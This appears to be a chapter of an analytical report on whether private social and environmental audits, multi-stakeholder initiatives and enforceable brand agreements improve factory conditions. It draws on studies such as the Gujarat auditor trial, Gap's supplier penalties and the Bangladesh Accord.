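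The effect of who pays is about 8 per cent, which is smaller than the idea of audit capture might suggest. But this figure only compares audits paid for by buyers with audits paid for by suppliers. The same firm did all the audits and wanted repeat business from both, so the comparison cannot show what an auditor with no client to please would have recorded. Even the strictest team also could not record violations that a factory had successfully hidden.

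Auditors also recorded fewer violations with every visit. They found nearly one fewer in a factory's second audit than in its first, and 2.8 fewer in its fourth. Factories may have fixed their problems, or they may have learned what auditors check. In a companion study, *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016) found that suppliers improved more when their auditors were highly trained, especially if the buyer took a cooperative approach to monitoring. This suggests that some of the improvement was real and that good auditors teach factories how to comply. But that study also relied on auditors' reports to measure improvement, and nobody went back to the factories to check them.

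### An experiment with independent auditors

Researchers did go back and check in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, though the auditors there measured pollution rather than working conditions. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant chooses and pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes seemingly strict safeguards. An auditing firm may work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it can lose its licence for false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

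With the state's pollution regulator, the researchers ran a two-year trial at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system, while the others went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
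- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

To measure accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the back-check readings varied. They then combined the scores for water and air pollutants:

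Δ = (Δ_water + Δ_air) / 2

An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks scored zero, and one who understated pollution scored below zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported far fewer violations than back-checkers found. The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met it, with 73 per cent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Back-checkers found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85 per cent of readings within the limits, while back-checkers found 56 per cent.

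Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from changing auditors' incentives, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some misreporting continued, but less than before, and auditors still put 39 per cent of smoke readings in the band just below the limit, against 14 per cent in the back-checks.

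Plants under the new system responded by polluting less: in a survey about six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, mostly because they discharged cleaner water. But the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70 per cent of the time when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10 per cent of the time when a plant was less than 50 per cent over. In terms of Harrison and Scorse's model of compliance, honest audits raised μ, the chance of being caught, but only the worst polluters faced a large penalty, *F*.

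Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this pay had its own effect. The researchers doubt that higher fees alone would have worked, because auditors whom nobody checks could simply keep the extra money. Two years may also be too short to show whether auditors would eventually collude with the back-checkers.

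Brands could copy much of this by paying into a common fund, assigning auditors at random and sending a second team to a fifth of the factories. But a back-checker in Gujarat could resample the same chimney, whereas a second social auditor may meet the same coached workers and read the same false payroll. The state regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity. A brand can withhold orders, but the sportswear company that Amengual and colleagues studied seldom used orders to reward or punish its suppliers.

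### Why companies keep commissioning audits

Almost all the auditors and company representatives whom LeBaron and colleagues interviewed knew about these weaknesses, and only two spoke positively about how well audits raise standards. A former sustainability director at a large American retailer said people in the field now generally understood that "audits don't work to achieve change". Companies nevertheless kept commissioning more audits. Apple, for example, increased its audits from 39 in 2007 to 640 in 2015.

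LeBaron and colleagues argue that companies keep using audits because audits serve the companies that buy them. Audits reassure investors and customers and give brands some information about risk, without changing a business model built on low prices and short deadlines. They also weaken the case for government inspection. Under California's law on supply chain transparency, for instance, large companies must disclose their efforts against modern slavery, including details of their audits. This encourages them to commission audits but does not require the audits to be any good. LeBaron and colleagues call the result an "illusion" of effective governance. It is also called compliance theatre, which is activity that shows compliance to outsiders without changing the conduct the rules are meant to govern. The director of a British auditing firm came close to admitting this by saying that most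 audits are "not trying to find things out" but trying to prove that something is not there.

The interviews are good evidence of who benefits from weak audits, but weaker evidence that anyone designed them to be weak. LeBaron and colleagues focused on consumer goods made in China, and chose suppliers who advertised both their famous customers and their certificates. Some interviewees gave the less cynical explanation that brands had no workable alternative. The Gujarat experiment makes that excuse harder to accept for anything a second visit can verify, such as fire exits and machine guards.

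Auditors reply that companies ask them to do too much with too little. Several said they had not sought the role of regulator. A sustainability manager at a global auditing firm called an audit "a diagnostic tool" and said that it "doesn't fix things", however often the auditors return. Another auditor said that factories would not make changes "just because we've said so". They have a point, because some of the abuses they miss happen in workshops they have no right to enter, to people who are not on the factory's books.

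An audit that finds a danger protects workers only if someone acts on it. Underwriters Laboratories audited the Tazreen Fashions factory in Bangladesh for Walmart and noted safety concerns, but did not recommend closing the factory or withdrawing business from it. In 2012 the factory burned down, killing more than 100 people.

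## Do initiatives that include unions and campaigners do better?

A brand that commissions an audit also decides what to do about the findings. A multi-stakeholder initiative reduces the brand's control by giving campaign groups, unions or universities a vote on the rules and on which companies may belong. That vote may achieve little, though. Unions helped found the Ethical Trading Initiative, but its code did not increase union membership at the worksites assessed in 2006. Results also depend on who holds the other votes, who pays the initiative's staff, and what happens to a company that ignores the rules.

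### Votes, dues and vetoes

Unions took part in the talks that led to the Fair Labor Association but walked out before it was founded. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights* (Anner, 2012) reports that the unions and several campaign groups wanted a living wage, disclosure of factory locations, and monitors independent of the companies. They also wanted to warn governments that restricted unions of possible consequences. The companies threatened to leave over this last demand. They then negotiated with the more moderate campaign groups and reached an agreement in April 1997 without the unions.

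The first board had six company representatives, six members from campaign groups, and a chair. Under the preliminary charter, kept in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, changing the code or the monitoring system required approval from two-thirds of the members on each side. Three company representatives could therefore block any such change, and so could three campaigners. This made it hard to weaken the code, but also hard to add anything the unions had asked for.

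Universities, which license their names and logos to clothing companies, later gained seats on the Fair Labor Association's board. The association says the board now has 19 members, with an independent chair and six each from companies, universities and civil society. The 2019–20 board included Nazma Akter of a Bangladeshi garment workers' federation, but unions have no block of seats.

Membership dues made up $3.7 million of the association's $4.35 million income in 2010, and companies paid about two-thirds of those dues. According to *Filling the governance gap*, the board votes on the budget, the dues and whether a company is eligible to take part. Companies can also leave for a more lenient scheme. One rival, Worldwide Responsible Apparel Production, started in 2000 with $1.3 million from the American clothing and footwear trade association. Anner argues that companies seldom have to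 threaten to leave, because the staff of any voluntary programme know that strict enforcement could drive members away.

Some of the unions and campaigners who had rejected the association joined student groups in backing an alternative, the Worker Rights Consortium. It takes no company funding and focuses on clothes with university logos.

| | Fair Labor Association | Worker Rights Consortium |
|---|---|---|
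| Company funding | About two-thirds of dues in 2010 | None |
| What prompts an inspection | Mainly random selection from members' suppliers | Workers' complaints |
| What the reports identify | The brand and the country | The factory by name |
| Inspections, 2002–2010 | 805 | 56 |

The consortium has no company members, so it doesn't risk losing any. It also can't expel a company, so it depends on universities to act on its findings.

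### What 805 audits found about unions

Anner coded all 805 of the association's audits, which recorded 14,401 violations. Health and safety made up 40 per cent of them, and wages, benefits and hours another 31 per cent. Freedom of association, meaning the right to form a union, bargain collectively and strike, accounted for only 5 per cent.

Factories might respect unions more than they respect fire regulations. To check, Anner compared the average number of freedom of association violations that auditors recorded per factory in each country with two sets of expert ratings of labour rights. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the audit results had correlations of only 0.16 and 0.31 with them. Both sets of experts rated Guatemala among the worst countries for labour rights, yet the association's auditors recorded none of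 these violations there between 2002 and 2010.

These violations are hard to detect, because a manager who sacks a union organiser can give another reason. But the association also reported less success in fixing the ones auditors did find. From 2007 to 2010 it reported full or partial success in fixing 38.5 per cent of freedom of association violations, the lowest rate for any category, compared with an average of 72 per cent for the others. The association judged its own success, so the true figures may be lower.

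The remedies were weak. The auditors proposed that the factory write a policy in 47 per cent of cases and hold training in 27 per cent. This helps a manager who does not know the law, but not one who is breaking it on purpose. Anner found no penalty for any freedom of association violation from 2002 to 2009. A supplier that used child labour, by contrast, could lose its contract immediately.

Anner's explanation is that companies want legitimacy and control. A brand gains if its monitors find child labour before a journalist does, but a strong union can strike and push up costs, and customers seem to care less about unions than about children. The association's report on Foxconn, which makes Apple's products in China, fits this account. The 197-page report gave detailed findings on eye strain, accidents and unpaid overtime. The association also told Foxconn to delete a ban on strikes from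 its staff handbook, although Chinese law gave workers no right to strike. Apple paid for the investigation, and the report didn't mention how Apple's short deadlines contributed to the overtime.

The Worker Rights Consortium was six times as likely as the Fair Labor Association to find violations of freedom of association. That figure overstates the difference between the two bodies, because the consortium goes where workers have complained, and workers often complain about attacks on their union. The Fair Labor Association also accepts complaints, and in the 19 it investigated over the same period, freedom of association made up 32 per cent of the violations. With the same board and funding, it found far more of these abuses when workers or their allies brought the case. But complaints depend on somebody being able to make them. Only three came from China and none from Vietnam, although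 by 2010 those two countries had more than half of the workers at members' suppliers.

### How Russell Athletic came to reopen a factory

In July 2008 the union at a Russell Athletic clothing factory in Honduras began negotiating a collective agreement. By October the talks had stalled, and Russell announced it would close the factory for economic reasons. The workers said managers had threatened to close the factory because of the union.

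Russell belonged to the Fair Labor Association, which commissioned two inquiries. The first examined documents at the parent company's headquarters in Kentucky and found no written evidence that the union was the reason. For the second, an auditing firm accredited by the association went to Honduras and reported no tangible evidence "beyond a shadow of doubt" of hostility to the union. Its auditors had interviewed many of the workers in groups inside the factory, at times with a manager outside the door.

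After labour groups protested, the association brought in Adrian Goldin, a consultant to the International Labour Organization, the UN labour agency. Goldin found that the auditors had given almost no weight to what workers said, and that the union was a significant reason for the closure. The association still concluded that the closure was mainly a business decision. It had in effect asked the workers to prove Russell's motive, although its own benchmarks required the employer in such a dispute to prove its reasons.

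Student activists then persuaded about 110 universities to cancel their contracts with Russell or let them lapse. Lynda Yanz, a member of the association's board from a Canadian campaign group, also pressed for a change. The association eventually ruled that Russell had violated the workers' rights and placed the company under review. Russell reopened the factory, recognised the union and bargained with it.

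Campaigners on the board helped, but the association changed its ruling only after Russell had begun to lose customers. Few other workers could count on the same pressure. Universities are unusual customers because they can end licences for a whole range of clothes and have students on campus who will protest if they don't. Russell also ran the factory itself, so it didn't have to persuade a supplier to reopen it.

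### Forty initiatives under review

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) covers 40 initiatives, including the Fair Labor Association. MSI Integrity, a research group that grew out of a Harvard Law School clinic, had studied such initiatives for ten years. It chose international ones that had several kinds of organisation on their governing bodies, set standards affecting human rights, and had some way to assure outsiders that members complied. They included the Ethical Trading Initiative and schemes for palm oil, fisheries and internet freedom.

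MSI Integrity concluded that these initiatives were unfit to hold companies to account, protect people from abuse or provide them with a remedy. Almost all had both companies and civil society groups on their boards, but only 13 per cent had representatives of the people they were supposed to protect, such as farm workers, and none gave those people a majority. Most required no unannounced audits. Of the 18 that could discipline members, 11 published a list of those they had suspended or expelled. Nearly a third had no procedure for hearing complaints from victims, and of the 27 that did, seven disclosed the outcomes.

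Campaign groups on these boards had less money and fewer staff than the companies, and major reforms usually needed the companies' agreement. A company that opposed a reform could delay it until the campaigners ran out of time or money. Standards were often weak too. Among eight prominent supply chain initiatives, only one required employers to pay a living wage by a fixed date, and only two recognised that brands needed to buy responsibly.

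This is stronger evidence about how the initiatives work than about what they achieve. MSI Integrity mostly examined rules, procedures and other people's research, and did not measure workplace conditions. Only five of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured their effect on the people concerned in the previous five years, so there was little evidence to review. This doesn't prove that the initiatives failed, but they could have collected more evidence in over two decades.

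MSI Integrity accepts that initiatives can spread knowledge, build trust and help to establish norms. Governments had published 23 national plans on business and human rights, and at least 16 of them mentioned such initiatives. Laws in many countries now require companies to investigate their supply chains and disclose the results, and Hugill and colleagues point out that these laws build on codes and monitoring. Initiatives also produce data. Anner could count the Fair Labor Association's failures only because the association, unlike most brands, puts its audits online.

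Auret van Heerden, who then ran the Fair Labor Association, defended it by arguing that a large brand's contract influences a supplier more than local labour law does. That is probably true in many places, but the brand has to be willing to use the contract. MSI Integrity worries most that governments will treat an initiative as a reason not to legislate, when they should see it as evidence of a gap in the law. It prefers regulation and agreements that workers can legally enforce.

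### Joining for the badge

A voluntary programme can also attract the companies with the most to hide, since they gain the most from joining if membership improves their reputation and nobody checks their conduct. Economists call this adverse selection. A related problem, moral hazard, arises when companies make less effort once membership protects them from criticism.

The best-known test is of Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association launched in 1989. It followed the Bhopal disaster and a decade in which the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Every member had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. Companies assessed themselves each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove,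 but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with non-members using government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored it on the difference:

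relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than others of its kind. King and Lenox combined these scores for each company, giving more weight to its larger plants.

In 1990 the members were larger and better known than other chemical companies. They also polluted more than companies of similar size in the same branch of the industry, and more of them worked in heavily polluting branches. Over the next six years they improved no faster than non-members. Some estimates showed them improving more slowly, but that difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies.

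The finding that members did not improve faster is more convincing than the idea that dirty companies joined to hide. The trade association required its existing members to adopt the programme, so many of the dirtier ones may have joined the association years earlier for other reasons, such as lobbying. King and Lenox found no sign of dirty companies rushing to join after 1990. They also note that members may have reported their emissions more carefully.

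The programme still gave the industry some protection from the mistakes of its worst companies, although members were not cleaning up any faster than outsiders. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began.

King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the association responded, after some resistance, by changing the programme's leadership, introducing outside verification and setting up a system to discipline companies that fell short. King believed these changes had helped, citing a 2005 paper that found participants had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

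Later studies with more years of data found no such benefit. Certification by an outside party became compulsory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

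The record on accidents before certification may be better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, and *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) lists it among the studies that found an improvement. If so, the codes may have made plants safer without certification adding anything. One likely reason is that the codes specified procedures, so a certifier could confirm that a company had a plan for reducing waste even if its emissions stayed the same. The audits continue at nearly 1,200 plants, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025).

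### Who can make a company pay

Expelling members seems to matter more than inspecting them. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) describes a comparison of four trade association programmes covering more than 4,000 companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. At least one programme tended to attract dirtier companies, while another tended to attract cleaner ones. The programmes that avoided attracting poor performers had a history of expelling members who broke the rules. With only four programmes, other differences between them could explain this pattern, but the theory of adverse selection predicts it.

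An expelled company can carry on as before unless its customers or the government care. Trade associations can do little more than expel members, because competition law usually prevents them from fining or boycotting competitors. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The institute belonged to the industry and had no unions or campaigners watching it, but its members knew that a regulator could close their plants.

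Unions and campaigners can bring in complaints that auditors miss and find customers who will act on them, though they cannot close a plant. The Worker Rights Consortium does this without depending on companies for money, but it reaches far fewer factories than the Fair Labor Association. In Honduras, the Fair Labor Association's own expert found that Russell had closed a factory largely because of a union, but the association did not act until the universities did.

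## When has private enforcement changed behaviour?

For years Gap Inc., the American clothing company, audited its suppliers with little penalty for failing. In mid-2016 it began warning failing factories that they could lose its orders. The audits stayed much the same, so researchers can estimate what the threat added. Amengual and Distelhorst (2020), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards*, studied both periods, using records from 2010 to 2019 for 1,366 factories in 33 countries. Gap gave them the data but did not fund the study or control its conclusions.

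### Just above and just below the pass mark

Gap audits each factory about once a year, over one or two days. Auditors look for more than 700 kinds of violation and deduct points for each one they find, with larger deductions for serious or repeated violations. A factory fails if its score falls below a fixed mark.

Before 2016, a failing factory got more visits from Gap's labour staff and more help with corrections, but it seldom lost business. New managers, who took over while brands were still under pressure from the Rana Plaza disaster, kept the help but also brought Gap's purchasing managers into meetings with failing factories, to tell them to pass the next audit or risk losing the contract. An informal "two strikes" rule usually gave a factory one more chance. According to Rotman Insights Hub's *Good intentions don't fix compliance violations — but consequences can*, Gap dropped more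 than 40 per cent of the factories that failed twice in a row in 2017 and 2018.

A failing factory's better result at its next audit isn't enough to show that Gap changed its behaviour. Some factories fail because the auditor came in a bad week, perhaps after a power cut had forced everyone to work late, and they would probably have recovered whatever Gap did. Under the scoring system that Gap adopted in 2015, 64 per cent of failing factories passed their next audit even before the threats began, a figure that on its own makes the cooperative approach look successful.

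Amengual and Distelhorst instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases on either side of a cut-off. Suppose the pass mark were 70. A factory scoring 69 and another scoring 71 would probably be much alike, and a single blocked exit might account for the difference, but only the first would fail. The researchers plotted each factory's score against its score at the next audit. They fitted one line to the factories that had failed and another to those that had passed, and measured how far apart the lines were at the pass mark:

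effect of failing = predicted next score just below the mark − predicted next score just above it

The method would fail if managers could aim for a bare pass, because the factories just above the passing mark would then be the ones whose managers had aimed for it. This was very hard to do at Gap, because the formula was confidential and even the auditors learned the score only after returning to the office and entering their findings. Amengual and Distelhorst also found no unusual cluster of scores just above the mark.

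### What failing changed once orders were at stake

The table shows how much failing raised a factory's next score, in points. The last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Factories compared | Audits used | Effect of failing | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative approach, 2010–2014 | 1,164 | −1.2 | −4.0 to 1.6 |
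| Cooperative approach, 2015 to mid-2016 | 172 | −2.2 | −19.6 to 15.1 |
| With penalties, mid-2016 to 2019 | 275 | 11.6 | 2.8 to 20.4 |
| With penalties, suppliers for six years or more | 73 | 25.9 | 9.6 to 42.3 |
| With penalties, suppliers for under six years | 84 | 3.8 | −10.8 to 18.4 |

From 2010 to 2014, failing made almost no difference. The estimate for the next 18 months was also near zero, but its interval is so wide that we can conclude little from it alone. After Gap began to threaten suppliers' orders, failing raised the next score by 0.8 standard deviations and cut the chance of failing again by 22 percentage points.

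Gap changed its scoring system in 2015, so the precise result for the early years and the later result with penalties are on different scales. Dividing each by the standard deviation of scores in its own period makes them roughly comparable. The largest effect that fits the 2010–2014 data is then about 0.14 standard deviations, and the smallest that fits the later data is just under 0.2. The two intervals are close but do not overlap, so we can be more confident that the threat of penalties helped than about how much it helped.

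Gap's own staff did most of the audits, and they might have gone easier on a factory that was one failure away from losing its orders. To check, Amengual and Distelhorst repeated the analysis using only audits by Better Work, a programme run by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank's International Finance Corporation. Better Work sends two inspectors unannounced, and they generally do not know how each brand turns their findings into a grade. These audits showed no effect before the penalties and a gain of 29 points afterwards. The 29-point figure comes from only 38 audits, with an interval of 5.5 to 53.1, so it confirms the direction of the effect but not its size.

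A manager who fears losing a contract has more reason to falsify the payroll, which can mislead even independent inspectors. Gap tried to discourage this by classing unauthorised subcontracting and a lack of transparency in documents among its most serious violations. Nobody has checked how much of the recorded improvement reflects concealment, though some of the changes, such as clearer exit routes, are hard to fake during an unannounced visit.

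In the cooperative years, factories that passed also received a plan for correcting their violations and some technical support. The comparison for those years therefore measures only what the failing grade and the extra attention added, so its poor result doesn't establish whether Gap's help was useless to everyone.

Even with penalties, factories remained far from full compliance. Factories that failed an audit averaged 21.6 violations, which fell to 16.3 at the next audit. The most serious violations fell from 0.8 to 0.2 per factory, although some of this drop would have happened anyway. Amengual and Distelhorst expect most factories to stop improving once they are safely above the pass mark. The gains were mostly in outcome standards such as pay, hours and safety, because social audits seldom detect violations of union rights.

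### When breaking the rule still pays

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people commit fewer offences when offending costs them more. Applied to a factory, the argument says that a breach pays when

G > p × L

where *G* is what the factory gains from the breach, *p* is the chance of detection and *L* is the penalty. Harrison and Scorse's condition for minimum wages, used earlier to explain the Indonesian campaigns, is a fuller version that also counts the wages a factory must pay if an inspector catches it.

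In an invented example, a factory saves 60,000 dollars a year by paying less than the legal rate for overtime, and an audit has an even chance of detecting this and failing the factory. If failure leads only to a corrective plan that takes 10,000 dollars' worth of managers' time, the expected cost is 5,000 dollars, far less than the factory saves by cheating.

Now suppose the factory has already failed once, and a second failure brings a 40 per cent chance of losing a customer whose future orders would earn it 500,000 dollars. The average penalty for a second failure is 0.4 × 500,000, or 200,000 dollars. With an even chance of detection, the expected cost of cheating is 100,000 dollars, so paying the overtime is cheaper. If the customer's future orders were worth only 200,000 dollars, the expected cost would be 40,000 dollars and cheating would still be cheaper than paying the overtime.

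Only Gap's long-term suppliers clearly responded to the threat of losing its business, possibly because they had more to lose. Suppliers tend to earn more from an established customer, and they may have adapted their planning to its systems. Before the penalties, long-term suppliers had responded no better than others to a failing grade, which suggests that loyalty or trust was not enough. The samples are small, though, and the difference between the two groups is only borderline statistically significant. The published version of the study, *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2025), also reports that suppliers in more competitive markets improved more. A threat to leave is probably more credible when the buyer can quickly find a replacement.

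Gap also had unusual power over its suppliers. It often bought more than a third of a factory's output, and half its suppliers had worked with it for over six years, while the average relationship between a buyer and a clothing supplier in Bangladesh lasts about two. A factory would be much less afraid of losing a small brand that placed occasional orders.

A supplier has more to lose from a cancelled contract when it has a long relationship with the buyer, but that relationship can also make the buyer reluctant to move its orders, as it did at the sportswear company Active. Gap made its threat to withdraw orders credible by having the managers who controlled them deliver it, and then by dropping factories that failed again.

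Dropping a factory can hurt its workers. As Amengual and colleagues point out, a buyer that leaves also loses its power to demand better conditions for the workers who remain. The Gap study measured compliance among factories that stayed in the supply chain, so it doesn't show what happened to workers at the others.

A smaller penalty can avoid some of this harm. Gap Inc.'s *Unauthorized Subcontracting* sets out one for suppliers that secretly send work elsewhere. Gap may fine the supplier and spend the money on projects to improve working conditions, and it ends the relationship only in severe or repeated cases. Such fines would partly fill the "missing middle" that Amengual and colleagues found at Active.

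### Where training and better management helped

Penalties raise *L* and better audits raise *p*, but a buyer can also reduce *G* by making it cheaper to comply. For example, a factory that relies on illegal overtime to finish its orders may not need it if it plans production better. Supporters of the cooperative approach argue that many violations come from ignorance or incompetence, and that managers who fear punishment will hide problems from the people who could help.

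The best example of this is Nike's programme to spread lean manufacturing, which improved compliance on wages and hours but not on safety. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* suggests that the programme worked by changing relations between managers and workers, because better management of rules alone should have improved safety as well. Unlike a code, lean manufacturing could also save suppliers money by reducing waste and delay. The programme's success is therefore weaker evidence that training will persuade a factory to follow a rule that only costs it money, such as one requiring a second fire exit.

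Other evidence suggests that how a factory is run affects how well it responds to a code. *Coupling Labor Codes of Conduct and Supplier Labor Practices* (Bird, Short and Toffel, 2019) covers 3,276 suppliers in 55 countries. It draws on more than 8,000 audits, all by one firm against a single code, according to Harvard D3's identically titled summary for managers (2019). Factories improved more between audits if they had a union or a management system certified to a standard such as ISO 9001 for quality or ISO 14001 for the environment. They improved less if they paid workers by the piece.

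Piece rates reward speed, which may conflict with rules on rest breaks and safe working. Bird and colleagues found that unions and certified management systems offset some of this effect, and that factories with both improved faster. These are associations, and capable managers might both obtain a certificate and fix violations without the certificate causing the improvement. Similarly, an employer willing to accept a union may also be more willing to follow other rules. Still, the result gives brands a reason to care about unions even if their main concern is safety or working hours.

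Laura Boudreau avoided this problem by using random assignment. *Multinational enforcement of labor law* reports her trial of safety committees at 84 Bangladeshi factories, which employed nearly 92,000 people. A 2013 law required factories with 50 or more workers to have a committee with equal numbers of workers and managers, but owners resisted and the government did little to enforce it. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of 29 mostly North American buyers, decided to enforce the law on its suppliers.

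Boudreau randomly chose 41 factories to start first. Two workers and two managers from each committee received two days of training and then drew up a plan of meetings, risk assessments and other tasks. For six months each factory had to send proof of each task within two or three days, and Alliance staff checked by phone and in person. The researchers sent their own assessors to inspect the factories and interview workers.

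After about five months, compliance with the committee law was 0.22 standard deviations higher in the factories where enforcement had begun than in those still waiting for it. A combined measure of physical safety and safety awareness was 0.16 standard deviations higher. In the 62 factories with clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by about 15 per cent. Official registers recorded slightly more injuries, mainly minor ones, perhaps because workers had become more willing to report them. Boudreau found no loss of wages or jobs and no sign that productivity had fallen.

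These gains were small and came mostly from better-managed factories. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers reported lower job satisfaction. At the final visit, about ten months after the start, compliance with the law was still better, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant. The trial was too small to measure any effect on deaths, which are rare, or on severe injuries.

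A factory that repeatedly failed to send the Alliance its evidence moved closer to suspension, and a suspended factory would lose the orders of all 29 buyers at once. The Alliance suspended 179 factories in its five and a half years. The comparison factories, which joined the committee programme only after the trial, had to follow the Alliance's other safety programmes under the same threat of suspension. The trial therefore measured what training and close monitoring add when a serious penalty already exists. Together with the Gap results, this suggests that penalties give factories a reason to comply, but that badly run factories may still need help to comply.

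### Public disclosure in Cambodia

Publishing a factory's audit results can affect its business with every customer, not only with the buyers who would see a private audit. Cambodia has tried this through Better Factories Cambodia, an inspection programme run by the International Labour Organization that all the country's garment exporters must join. The programme grew out of a 1999 trade agreement in which the United States offered Cambodia larger export quotas if working conditions improved. It published results under each factory's name at first, stopped in the mid-2000s after the quota system had ended, and resumed in 2014.

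Research comparing these periods has generally found that factories improved more when the programme named them. This is moderate evidence at best. Disclosure applied across the industry, so there was no unaffected group of similar Cambodian exporters for comparison. The end of the quotas also removed a national reward for good conditions around the time naming stopped, so the two effects are hard to separate.

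Disclosure also works only if customers care about the results. Amengual and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Chikako Oka, which found that Cambodian factories meeting certain standards, such as health and safety, could secure lasting orders from buyers concerned about their reputation. A factory selling to less well-known brands would have less to fear from a bad published report.

### Tomato buyers who must stop buying

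Gap could have abandoned its penalties at any time, because it had not promised anyone else that it would impose them. The Fair Food Program removes much of this discretion. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation in Florida, created the programme after years of campaigning against fast-food chains and supermarkets that bought Florida tomatoes. Large buyers, including McDonald's and Walmart, have signed legally binding agreements with the coalition. They pay a small premium that goes towards workers' wages, and they must stop buying from any grower the programme suspends.

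Workers teach other workers about their rights during paid time on the farms. They can call a complaint line at any hour, and a separate monitoring body, the Fair Food Standards Council, investigates the calls and audits the growers. If it finds, for example, that a supervisor has cheated pickers of their pay, the grower must correct this or face suspension, which stops its sales to all participating buyers. Penalties come faster for the worst abuses, such as forced labour.

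In terms of Becker's condition, education and the complaint line raise *p*, because the people who see abuses every day can report them. The binding agreements raise *L* and make the grower more certain to incur it. This is a stronger design than Gap's, which relied mostly on a yearly audit to detect abuses and let one buyer decide how to respond.

The evidence for the programme's results is promising but weaker than that from Gap. Most of it comes from the programme's own records and outside case studies. Almost all of Florida's large tomato growers joined at around the same time, leaving few similar farms for comparison. Before the programme began, federal prosecutors had brought several forced-labour cases involving Florida farms. The programme's later record of complaints resolved, wages recovered and growers suspended makes it likely that conditions improved, but does not give a reliable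 estimate of how much.

It is also unclear how far the model can spread. Re:Structure Lab's *Cooperation and Punishment in Private Regulation of Labor Standards* notes that campaigners have long promoted alternatives such as enforceable brand agreements, but none has reached a significant scale. The tomato growers were concentrated in Florida and sold to a fairly small number of large buyers, which made it easier for those buyers to act together. A clothing factory with dozens of customers could lose the few that had signed such an agreement and keep selling to the rest.

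## How did the Bangladesh Accord make promises enforceable?

Clothing brands dealt with part of this problem in Bangladesh by signing together. The Bangladesh Accord, a five-year factory safety agreement between brands and unions, began in May 2013 with at least 40 companies. By July 2015 it had 220, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. It is the best-known enforceable brand agreement, a contract that unions or worker groups can enforce against brands. Unions and campaigners had been offering brands much the same contract for over a year before the Rana Plaza building collapsed on 24 April 2013, but only two companies had signed.

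### Why brands signed in 2013

Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network, which helped negotiate the agreement, traced its origins in *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013). After each disaster, unions and campaigners asked brands for independent inspections, public reports and support for repairs.

| Disaster in Bangladesh | Deaths | What brands did next |
|---|---|---|
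| Garib & Garib fire, February 2010 | 21 | Met unions in Dhaka and compared their own programmes |
| That's It Sportswear fire, December 2010 | 29 | Discussed a binding memorandum, which PVH and Tchibo signed in 2012 |
| Tazreen Fashions fire, November 2012 | At least 112 | Nobody else signed; four retailers proposed an industry-led scheme |
| Rana Plaza collapse, April 2013 | More than 1,100 | More than 40 signed a binding agreement within a month |

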